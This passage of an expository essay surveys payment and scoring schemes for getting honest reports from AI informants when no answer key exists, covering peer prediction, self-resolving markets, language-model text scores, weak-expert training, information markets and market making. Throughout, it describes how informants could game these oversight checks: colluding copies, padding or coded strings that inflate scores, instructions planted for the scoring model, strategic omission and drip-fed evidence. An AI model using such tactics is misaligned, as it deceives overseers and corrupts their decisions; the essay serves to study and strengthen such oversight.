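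If the overseer doesn't know which model the informants use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score once for each candidate model and paying the lowest. This worked in tests where each cheater picked one of two models at random, but it fails against informants who combine models. Suppose two informants both say "toxic" whenever either of two models does. If the models are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the informants earn 0.244 whichever model the overseer conditions on. Grouping questions by both models' labels at once reduces their payment to zero and leaves diligent informants with 0.130. But the number of groups doubles with each added model, and every group needs enough questions to estimate agreement.

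Conditioning on the overseer's labels separates what informants know from what the overseer's model knows, but it doesn't fully separate private information from derivations. If two informants can both complete an analysis that the overseer's model can't, they earn as much for it as for private facts that predict the truth equally well. A private fact may also earn nothing. Suppose one informant tests many releases on customers' machines, while its only peer reads logs that the overseer has already read. Given the overseer's labels, the peer's labels add no information about crashes, so the first informant's labels can't agree with them beyond chance. A label scheme can pay for private tests only if a peer also has relevant evidence that the overseer lacks.

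### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A market can pay for a fact that only one informant holds, because later informants can take it into account. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Informants report one at a time, each seeing all earlier forecasts, and after every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last forecast is r, an informant that moved the forecast from q_old to q_new receives

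Σ_y r(y) · log( q_new(y) / q_old(y) ).

The last few informants receive a flat fee instead. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies the scheme as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market.

Suppose the overseer opens the release market at 70% and nobody will ever learn whether the software crashed. An informant whose private test went badly moves the forecast to 90%. If everyone is honest, it expects the last forecast to average 90% too, so it expects to earn 0.168 bits, the same as if the outcome were later revealed.

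The informant can influence the forecast that determines its pay, so it could be rewarded for a false report. If the last forecaster had no evidence of its own and believed every report, the informant could claim a good result, move the forecast to 30% and earn 0.489 bits. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty becomes strictly the best strategy once enough informants with their own evidence report afterwards. For yes-or-no evidence that is right 80% of the time, their formula requires six such informants. Informants who coordinate by all repeating the same forecast, regardless of their evidence, earn zero.

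The proof assumes that once the truth is known, one informant's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Copies of one model that have read the same documents violate this assumption, and six of them may add no more evidence than one. Suppose the logs support 70% but every copy misreads them as supporting 90%. The first copy to report earns 0.168 bits because the last forecaster makes the same mistake. In a market settled by real outcomes, it would lose 0.222 bits on average.

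As in an ordinary market, only the overseer's opening forecast separates facts from shared derivations. But if that forecast is poor here, no outcome will ever reveal it.

There is little practical evidence for settling markets on later forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a conventional market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues call for their own design to be tested and leave open what happens when evidence is costly to gather.

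They also suggest that an overseer with enough trusted informants could have those informants report last. This is probably the safest version for AI informants, as long as the trusted ones have evidence the others couldn't have drawn from shared training data.

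## Paying for written reports when no answer key exists

Many reports are text, such as a review of a paper or an account of a test. The schemes for labels count how often two informants agree, but two careful reviewers almost never write the same sentence. Researchers have instead used a language model to estimate how well one written report predicts another.

### Measuring what one text tells about another

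A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To find the probability of an existing text y, the overseer runs the model over it and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. It can then put another text, x, in the prompt and do the same again. The difference

log Pr[y | x] − log Pr[y]

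is the pointwise mutual information between the two texts. A difference of 5 nats means that reading x made y about 148 times as probable. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average difference over many pairs of reports is the mutual information between them.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, built a payment rule on this idea, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). The earliest peer-prediction scheme required the overseer to know how informants' reports are related. GPPM uses a language model to estimate this. An informant that reports x_i receives log Pr[x_j | x_i], where x_j is another informant's report on the same item. The informant can't influence log Pr[x_j], so subtracting it would not change the informant's incentives.

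The guarantee assumes that the peer works hard and reports honestly, and that the model's predictions of the peer's report are within ε of the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. An informant then gains at most ε in score by lying or working less. But ε covers the whole text, so an error of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 300-token review.

### Reviews that only repeat the abstract

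A reviewer who has only skimmed a paper's abstract can predict much of what another reviewer will write. Lu and colleagues therefore propose GSPPM, a variant that adds a synopsis θ to the prompt and pays log Pr[x_j | x_i, θ]. If the synopsis is the abstract, a review that only repeats it can't improve the prediction, so it earns no more than an empty review. Adding the synopsis doesn't change the guaranteed advantage of a careful review over a superficial one.

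They tested both versions on reviews written for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, when reviewers seldom used language models. They scored one human review against another of the same paper, then replaced the first with a review by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and scored that instead. They used Llama-2 70B to compute the probabilities. Before scoring, they had GPT-4 rewrite every review in a standard format to remove summaries of the paper and differences in style.

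Across 500 comparisons without the abstract in the prompt, GPT-4's reviews scored 2.9 lower than the human ones on average, and GPT-3.5's scored 10.0 lower. With the abstract, the gaps were 5.4 and 9.2, and the differences varied less from one comparison to the next. An overseer would need about 200 reviews without the abstract, or 30 with it, for the average gap between people and GPT-4 to reach two standard errors, so a single review's score is weak evidence of who wrote it.

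Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted these rules to measure how informative a model's reviews are. Their score, GEM, is the pointwise mutual information between a review and a human reference review, after the same kind of rewriting. GEM-S conditions on a synopsis:

log Pr[y | x, θ] − log Pr[y | θ].

The researchers compared both scores with grades that GPT-4o gave the reviews directly. The table's correlations are with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The other columns show how far the average score moved, in standard deviations, when they altered or replaced human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023.

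| Score | Correlation with instructor's grades | Every other sentence deleted | Replaced by a review of the abstract alone | Reworded by GPT-4o | Padded with empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.43 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S, given the abstract | 0.48 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o as grader | 0.54 | −1.29 | +0.72 | +0.19 | +0.11 |

GPT-4o's judgments agreed most closely with the instructor's, but it rated reviews that another model had written from the abstract alone higher than reviews by people who had the whole paper. Conditioning on the abstract tripled the penalty for the model-written reviews.

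### Later tests

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested three measures on ten tasks: GPPM, another estimate of mutual information, and a measure of their own. They told some language models to do each task faithfully and others to distort their answers or make little effort. On every task, all three measures gave the faithful models higher scores on average.

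The three measures did worse on individual pairs of reports. Robertson and Koyejo checked how often a pair of faithful reports scored higher than a pair containing one faithful report and one bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. On translation and summarisation, the measures reached between 0.64 and 0.77. On ICLR reviews, GPPM reached only 0.42, the other estimate 0.48, and Robertson and Koyejo's own measure 0.54. Two good reviews of the same paper may discuss different problems, so they may share little beyond the topic.

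Their own measure uses a model to judge whether two reports describe the same source. The score is the share of matched pairs the model accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. This needs no token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. *PromptNCE* (2026) also avoids them, by prompting a model to state probabilities in its answer.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Language-model judges again agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate. The most robust measure was a new one that splits the reference into separate statements and has a model judge whether the report supports each one. The model does the same with statements from an unrelated reference, and that support is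 subtracted from the score, so generic remarks that support both sets of statements add little to the score.

### A 0.135B model that rewards an 8B model

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to train a language model. Several models, called participants, answer the same question, and each answer is scored in three steps.

1. One participant's answer becomes the source, A_s, and another's becomes the target, A_t.
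2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the target's probability with and without the source in its prompt.
3. The source earns log Pr[A_t | A_s] − log Pr[A_t].

The participants and experts rotate through all the combinations. The answers include the full written reasoning, usually 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the final answer does.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and the best-paying one, if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. If their priors instead are drawn independently from one distribution and differ by a bounded amount, honesty is within ε of the best strategy once there are enough participants and experts. Their formula for how many are enough gives about 1,300 of each for four possible answers, moderate limits on the priors (2 nats in total), an ε of 0.1 and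 90% confidence. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives 1.6 million. Smaller groups may do well in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them told to deceive, and one expert, SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained the 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using SmolLM or a 7B model as a judge.

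Further tests measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, with experts of 0.135B to 7B parameters and participants of 2B to 27B. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness more than one who can work out most of the case alone, which increases the difference between what honest and misleading testimony earn.

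The detailed results are less regular. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. One of the best results came from a 7B expert with 1.5B participants. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.10 with the 0.135B expert, 0.19 with a 0.5B one and −0.16 with a 7B one. They point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one. When they compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

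Deceptive participants can also support one another. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a related way to reward honesty without an answer key. The reward is based on how often each pair of answers occurs together.

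### What this reward pays for

The training questions came from mathematics problems, exams and reading tests. A good answer required a derivation or general knowledge, and no participant had a private source. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can favour truthful answers, but it gives little evidence that the reward would get an informant to find or disclose private facts.

The formula doesn't separate information the overseer lacks from computation it could redo. It subtracts only what the expert could predict without the source's answer, and a 0.135B model can predict very little. This weakness seems to make a small expert hard to deceive, but it also makes the expert a poor baseline. As with any weak baseline, an informant could earn a reward for summarising the overseer's own logs, as long as other informants mention the same findings.

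As with labels, an informant gets no reward for reporting a private fact if no peer has related evidence. In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group of informants, so that none can be sure it is the only one that knows something, but they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. Such a group may help less in training, because a model can learn which facts go unrewarded without reasoning about what its peers know.

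So the reward pays for whatever two informants share and the expert lacks, whether it is private or derived. An overseer can remove much of the derived part by giving the expert a conditioning text Z, which stands for the public inputs, and paying

log Pr[A_t | A_s, Z] − log Pr[A_t | Z].

Applying the GEM-S formula to the training reward in this way is an inference from the two methods, and Qiu and colleagues did not test it. To pay for private facts as well, the overseer would have to give at least two informants access to each private source, for example by having both test the release on the customer's machine.

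### Choosing the conditioning text

Suppose two informants have read the logs and tested the release. The overseer uses the second informant's report as the reference, and it contains one finding from the logs and one from the test. The first informant can report either the log finding alone or both findings. The numbers below are invented log-probabilities of the reference, in nats.

| Conditioning text | No report | Log finding only | Both findings | Payment for log finding only | Payment for both |
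|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −32 | −24 | −13 | 8 | 19 |
| Release notes | −31 | −24 | −13 | 7 | 18 |
| Full logs | −29 | −24 | −13 | 5 | 16 |
| Overseer's draft, which states the log finding | −24 | −24 | −13 | 0 | 11 |

The test result adds 11 in every row, while the payment for the log finding depends on the conditioning text.

Short summaries such as release notes or an abstract are easy to use but leave out most of the public inputs. On the ICLR reviews, for example, several large models scored higher than the human reviewers under GEM, and under GEM-S with the abstract. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues suspected that the models were listing strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When they added a summary of those points to the synopsis, the human reviewers scored highest. Even then, much of what the score rewarded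 was probably careful analysis of a public document, since the overseer had the rest of each paper.

Conditioning on the full public file leaves nothing out, but the scoring model has to be able to use the file. In the table, the model infers only part of what the logs imply, so the log finding still earns 5. A very small model may not be able to fit the logs in its prompt.

The overseer can do the analysis in advance by preparing its own draft answer, so that it doesn't pay for conclusions it could have drawn itself. A strong solver can write the draft from the public inputs, and even a weak scoring model can then recognise when a report reaches the same conclusion. Like any other baseline, the draft has to be finished before the overseer reads any reports. The overseer will still pay for conclusions it could have drawn but didn't write down. It can miss fewer of these by combining several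 drafts and adding the parts of the public file that fit.

Conditioning on a draft also helps when informants copy the same language model. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that their method might give GPT-4o the highest score if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o. Putting several GPT-4o drafts in the conditioning text should remove much of that advantage, for the same reason that conditioning on a model's labels does.

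### Raising the score without adding facts

By the data-processing inequality, rewording or padding a report can't raise its true mutual information with the reference. The overseer only has an estimate, though. Xu, Lu and colleagues show that if the estimate is always within ε of the true value, on average, such changes gain at most 2ε. The estimate has to be this accurate for manipulated reports too, and the model producing it may be least accurate on text designed to mislead it.

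Robertson and Koyejo found such errors on a summarisation task. Adding a fixed string of Xs, which contain no information, to the reports raised one estimate of mutual information. Inserting short codes derived from the context raised GPPM's scores even more. If two reports carry the same code because they share a source, their true mutual information may also rise, so a better estimate wouldn't solve the problem.

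Informants could also be paid for useless details. Robertson and Koyejo note that an informant could add as many details about the source as possible, a strategy they did not test. Conditioning on the public file should make public details worthless, but two informants could still earn money by both giving the serial number of the customer's machine, because the score measures how well one report predicts another, not whether it helps the overseer decide about the release. The overseer can limit this by first reducing the reference to claims that bear on its question.

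Informants that write in the same style also predict each other's wording. Rewriting all the reports in one format raised GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43. But the rewriting model may drop an unusual detail that came from a private source, so the overseer should check that such details remain.

A report can also contain instructions to the scoring model. In Lu and colleagues' version of GPPM for models that don't reveal token probabilities, the model rates how strongly a report supports each point in the peer's review, from −3 to 3. A report could tell the model to answer 3 every time. Scores based on token probabilities are harder to attack this way because the reference text is fixed, but an informant could still add a list of guesses and present them as the other reviewer's comments. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested six manipulations, including rewording, padding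 and exaggeration, but not instructions of this kind.

Subtracting the score for an unrelated reference should cancel an instruction in the report to approve everything, but not one to approve only statements about this release. A separate model can extract the factual claims and discard the rest before scoring. That model also reads the report and could follow such instructions, so the overseer should test it with planted ones.

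### When a trusted text exists

Sometimes the overseer has a text it trusts, such as an expert's review of a sample of the items or the customer's account of what happened after the release. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) develops textual scoring rules for this case, using reviews students wrote of each other's homework. A language model turns the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each review agrees with a point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The share of instructor reviews that agree with a point is the prior, and a proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's.

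One such rule is V-shaped, like the rules for forecasts with a cap on each payment. Suppose one homework in ten gets the base case wrong. In the version described in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a student who correctly reports the error earns 1, and one who correctly reports that the base case is fine earns 0.56. Saying nothing earns 0.50, a false alarm earns 0.44, and calling a wrong base case correct earns 0. A student who guesses either way earns 0.50 on average, the same as for saying nothing. By contrast, Lu, Wu and colleagues warn that invented comments may score higher when a language model simply grades the reviews.

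The overseer could replace the prior with its own baseline for each point, though neither paper tests this. If the public inputs already make it 90% sure of something, a report that correctly repeats it would earn 0.56, barely more than saying nothing, while one that correctly contradicts it would earn 1. The overseer could also pay an informant that alone knows the result of a private test, because the report is scored against the customer's account, not another informant's report. But the list of points comes from the trusted texts, so a fact that none of them mentions earns nothing.

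## Paying by the overseer's judgement after reading the information

When the overseer will never learn the outcome, has no trusted text and knows of no second informant with related evidence, it can still read the report and pay what it thinks the information was worth. In principle this can reward a fact that only one informant holds. But the overseer has to choose the payment after it has the information, and the informant may know more about the subject than it does.

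### The inspection paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. An inventor has an idea worth ω to an investor and could earn a fraction α of that by developing it alone. Once the inventor has disclosed the idea, the investor gets ω − P by paying a price P and ω by paying nothing. The inventor expects not to be paid, so it discloses nothing and earns only αω.

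Unlike people, software can forget an idea on purpose. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study games in which a player can commit to forgetting, and their first application is the inspection paradox. A seller can safely show information to a buyer that is certain to forget whatever it rejects.

Both sides can make the promise credible by running their agents in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program and proves to outsiders which program it is running. The agents bargain inside it, and the program deletes everything unless they reach a deal. In the model by Stephenson and colleagues, the inventor discloses the whole idea and the two sides split the gain from trade equally. An inventor that could earn half the idea's value alone ends up with 75% of it.

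The hardware can also be breached. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret so that k hardware providers would have to collude to steal it. If each has a chance p of being caught and the penalty is C, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth less than

k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

When p is 20%, a single provider can protect a secret worth a quarter of the penalty, while a scheme that ten providers would have to break together can protect one worth 83 times the penalty.

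An informant also has to believe that the deletion will happen. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question. Another model rated how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.303 when the models were told there was no secure environment and 0.445 when they were told there was one. Adding a successful hardware check raised the average only to 0.468, and three of the ten models disclosed less. A failed check cut it to 0.091. The checks were simulated, but the results suggest that a secure environment alone won't get current models to disclose everything.

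None of these mechanisms are needed when the payment is training reward, because the overseer reads the model's output before scoring it. They matter more when the overseer buys information from an outside company.

### The information bazaar

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market in which the buyer forgets any information it doesn't buy. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes, each containing a full passage and its price. The buyer's agent picks three quotes, and a language model reads them and decides which to buy. The agent erases the rest, may ask follow-up questions based on what it bought, and then writes an answer.

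The sellers' documents were 725 papers about language models. A model wrote each of the 110 questions from a passage that answers it. When GPT-4 could read passages before buying, it bought only the passage that answers the question 17% more often than when it saw only paper and section titles. The increase was 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Inspection also led to better answers for the same spending, as judged by GPT-4. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about $50.

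The researchers also tested whether models would pay twice for the same information by offering each one two rewordings of a passage at the same price. GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided buying both, but GPT-3.5 reliably avoided this only when its prompt had it act out an argument between someone who wanted the best information and someone worried about overspending. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

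Even with perfect forgetting, the decision to buy or reject can reveal the information. Suppose the overseer forecasts a 70% chance of a crash and will ship the release only if the forecast falls below 50%. Its agent inspects the private test result and buys it only if it would change whether the release ships. The agent buys a good result, which lowers the forecast to 30%, but rejects a bad one, which raises it to 90%, because the overseer was already going to hold the release. An overseer that knows what was on offer can then infer from the rejection that the test went badly, without paying. Valuing the result by how much it improves the forecast avoids this, because even a bad result then has value (0.168 bits, compared with 0.489 for a good one).

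### One fact that corrects another

An overseer can read a report in full and still misjudge its value. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a forecasting example. To apply their numbers to a release, suppose the overseer initially puts the chance of a crash at 10%. The informant knows that the same version crashed at another customer, which would raise the forecast to 40%. It also knows that the other customer had unusually old hardware, which would then lower the forecast to 20%.

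If the overseer pays for the improvement it sees right after reading, it compares its new forecast r with its old one q and pays the expected gain in log score,

Σ_y r(y) · log( r(y) / q(y) ).

The first fact alone earns 0.449 bits. Both facts together earn 0.064, so the informant mentions the crash and leaves out the hardware.

A suspicious overseer might notice the omission. In the example, the other possible finding about the hardware would raise the forecast to 50%, so an informant that had found this would gain by mentioning it. The overseer could therefore infer from the informant's silence that the hardware was old. Schlegel and Sun note that this kind of reasoning, called unravelling in economics, can force even sellers with bad news to disclose it. But it works only if the overseer knows that the informant looked at the hardware, and often the overseer doesn't know what is missing.

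### Buying advice about what to buy

In a market, the overseer's agent can ask for help judging an offer. Before buying the report of the crash, it asks other sellers whether the report is worth buying, and one of them offers the fact about the hardware. The agent can ask for advice about that offer too, and so on down to a fixed depth.

The agent has to remember the advice it buys. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. A third sells advice about those two offers, which is that boiling removes the toxins. An agent that uses this advice only to choose between the first two facts, then discards it, will eat rice. If it remembers the advice, it will eat boiled legumes, the best option.

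Their recursive inspection protocol therefore carries all purchased information forward to the final decision. They prove that, before seeing any offers, a Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that pays for the advice it uses. But the theorem takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the right correction. If the seller of the first fact is the only one that knows about the hardware, it has little reason to offer a correction that could lose it the sale.

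### Revaluing every contribution at the end

For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a marginal-value mechanism that uses copies of one model in place of competing sellers. The first copy gives the overseer a report. A second copy may add to it or correct it, then a third, until a copy expects that anything it could add would earn less than nothing. After each report, the overseer records the action it would take at that point, a_n. At the end it uses everything it has read to value each step:

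R_n = E[ U(a_n) − U(a_{n−1}) | all reports ] − p_n.

U is the value of an action to the overseer, and p_n is the price of the report. For a forecast under the log score, and leaving out the price, this is the payment rule from Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, in which the last forecast replaces the outcome. But here the informants supply facts and arguments, and the overseer makes every forecast itself.

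The table compares the two ways of paying for the example, in bits.

| What the copies report | Paid for immediate effect | Revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The crash, and nobody adds to it | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| The crash, then another copy adds the old hardware | 0.449, then 0.132 | −0.068, then 0.132 |
| One copy reports both facts | 0.064 | 0.064 |

A copy that mentions only the crash now risks losing 0.068 bits, because another copy can earn 0.132 by mentioning the hardware. The first copy does better by reporting both facts.

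The number of copies must not be fixed. The payments add up to the overseer's final valuation of the whole change from the first forecast to the last. A fixed group of copies could therefore collect 0.449 bits in total if they all kept quiet about the hardware, compared with 0.064 if they disclosed it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on the possibility that one more copy will join and break the agreement to keep quiet. For the same reason, each copy's reward should depend only on its own contribution.

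### What happens in equilibrium

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the outcome when every copy makes its best choice at every point the exchange could reach. The first copy gives a report that no later copy can profitably add to, either because nothing is worth adding or because a further copy would refute any addition, so the later copies stay silent. Of all such reports, the first copy picks the one the overseer values most on reading it.

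Such a report isn't always the most useful one. Their counterexample can be told as a choice between shipping a release and holding it, where the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Holding is right, but the overseer leans towards shipping. One cheap fact favours holding, a second cheap fact seems to rebut the first, and a third shows that the rebuttal is wrong but costs 100. If the first copy discloses the fact that favours holding, another copy can earn 1 with the rebuttal, which leaves the first with −1. No copy will answer the rebuttal with the third fact, because that would cost 100 and earn 1. So the first copy says nothing, and the overseer makes the wrong choice and ships.

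No sensible overseer would spend 100 to gain 1. The overseer loses because it never hears the first fact, which was cheap and would have led it to the right decision. The copy that threatens to rebut that fact has the same information and could tell that holding is right, yet the scheme would pay the copy for restoring the wrong choice.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the overseer can never lose more than the cost of defending the right answer, but haven't proved it. In this example that limit would be 100 when only 1 is at stake, so it would guarantee nothing. The problem is likely to be worst for conclusions that are easy to attack but take a long argument to defend.

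### Market making

An earlier proposal, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), covers the case where the overseer wants a forecast or the answer to a yes-or-no question. It trains two models, here called the predictor and the trader.

1. The predictor estimates the probability p_t that the overseer will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The trader writes an argument or presents evidence, aiming to change that estimate as much as possible.
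3. The predictor reads it and makes a new estimate, and the two repeat this until the estimates settle.
4. The overseer reads everything the trader wrote and gives its own probability, p*.

The predictor's reward in each round is the log score of its estimate p_t against the overseer's final view p*: p* · log p_t + (1 − p*) · log(1 − p_t). The trader's reward is |p_{t+1} − p_t|, which is how far it moved the predictor's estimate. After training, the overseer discards the trader and asks the predictor directly.

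In the example of the crash and the old hardware, an untrained predictor would move from 10% to 40% and then to 20%, so the trader would earn 0.30 and then 0.20. With training, the predictor should learn to expect the correction and move straight to 20%. If it can work out or remember both facts, it should eventually predict 20% before the trader writes anything. A stable estimate would then show what the overseer would believe after hearing every argument the trader could make.

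Hubinger requires the trader to be myopic, which means it must optimize only its reward in the current round. A trader that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces to collect more reward in total. It could also disclose facts at random, because it would get no reward if the predictor anticipated everything. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that training produces a myopic model. Hubinger also acknowledges that the overseer may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, in which case the estimate would settle on the wrong answer.

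### The experiments of November 2025

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that existing language models could play both roles without further training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, also without training. One model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second instance of the same model then wrote a one-sentence argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, without making up information. The exchange stopped after ten judgements, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

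Gho and colleagues measured how accuracy changed from the first judgement to the final one for 16 models. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
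|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Individual results ranged from a gain of 20.08 points to a loss of 3.46, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Medium-sized models gained most. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 14 points on average, while the two open-weight GPT models got slightly worse. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they don't give the figures for that comparison.

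The trader in these experiments was the same model as the predictor and had no private source of information, so it could contribute only knowledge the predictor already had and arguments the predictor might have found by thinking longer. Gho and colleagues didn't compare this with letting a model reconsider its answer ten times without a trader, so it is unclear how much the trader's arguments helped. The experiments also provide no evidence about rewards, because neither model received any.

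### Changes of mind the overseer would have reached alone

All of these schemes pay for changing the overseer's mind, even if it would have changed its mind without help. Suppose the overseer hasn't read its logs and starts at 50%. An informant summarises the logs, which moves the forecast to 70%, and then reports that its own private test went badly, which moves it to 90%. Under the marginal-value mechanism, the informant earns 0.363 bits for the summary and 0.168 bits for the test result. Averaged over good and bad test results, these payments are the same as under a market scoring rule that opens at 50%.

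The remedy is again for the overseer to record its own analysis first, so that the paid reports start from 70%. The marginal-value mechanism offers a convenient way to do this. The overseer first runs unpaid copies of the model that have the public inputs but no private source, and lets them add to and correct one another until they run out of useful points or reach the budget. The paid informant then gets credit only for what it adds to their conclusions. Derivations that exceed the budget still earn something, as do any that the overseer could have redone but the unpaid copies missed.

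The overseer may also keep thinking after the paid reports begin. If it notices something in its own logs while reading about the test, its forecast changes and the informant gets the credit. A human overseer can write down such thoughts and treat them as unpaid contributions. A language model overseer has a better option, because it can be run twice from the state it was in before it read the report, once with the report and once with only the same extra thinking time. The overseer then pays for the difference between the two forecasts.

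The bazaar needs this comparison too. A buyer's agent that holds the overseer's files can recognise a passage it already has, but will find it harder to recognise an unstated conclusion that follows from the files. Like any baseline solver, the agent should therefore answer from the files before it opens the offers.

### Facts that only one informant holds

The marginal-value mechanism assumes that every copy has the same information. This makes a misleading report risky, because another copy can always expose it. When only one informant ran the test, nobody else can correct its report.

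If the overseer believes every report, an informant can claim a good result whatever the test showed. The claim moves the forecast from 70% to 30% and earns the informant 0.489 bits, as in the self-resolving market. An honest informant earns 0.275 bits on average and also has to pay for the test.

A more sceptical overseer doesn't solve this. In the model of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a report is evidence only of what the informant chose to say. If the overseer knows that the informant will claim a good result whatever happened, it should ignore the claim and stay at 70%. It then pays nothing for invented results, but it also pays nothing to an honest informant that it can't tell apart from a dishonest one.

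If the overseer runs the informant model itself, it can copy the model and its context after the test, so each copy also has the private fact. When the informant reports a bad result as good, a copy that reveals the real result moves the forecast from 30% to 90% and earns 1.146 bits, while the informant loses 0.978. Hubinger proposes something similar for market making, where each new trader can question a saved copy of the previous one and inspect its internal workings.

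In market making, however, the predictor has to work without the trader after training. Its prediction can't reflect the result of a test that someone runs later, so it would still be 70%. To learn the result, the overseer would have to keep the trader or give the predictor access to the test.

Copying isn't possible when an outside company runs the informant. The overseer could ask for a second informant with access to the customer's machine, or ask for the test to run in a trusted execution environment, which proves which program produced the result. That wouldn't prove the machine was set up like the customer's.

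Copies also need evidence, such as the test's output, to give the overseer a reason to believe them. If the informant kept only a one-line summary, the copies have no more evidence than the overseer does. Even if one copy remembers the real result, the overseer sees only two conflicting statements and can't tell which to believe.

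## What debate and consultancy reward when evidence is hidden and when it is visible

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Debate relies on their disagreement, which can help an overseer if each system has to answer the other and show evidence. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The judge is the overseer or a weaker model that stands in for it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions people can't easily check. Consultancy came later, mainly as a comparison for debate.

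### Who earns what

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people play all the roles. The judge gives each answer a probability before the debate and after every round, and decides when to stop. Each debater then scores

log₂ p,

where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge stops at 80% for answer A, the debater for A scores −0.32 and the debater for B scores −2.32, whichever answer is correct. Only the judge's score depends on the truth. It is the log of the final probability of the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A consultant earns the same kind of score as a debater but has no opponent.

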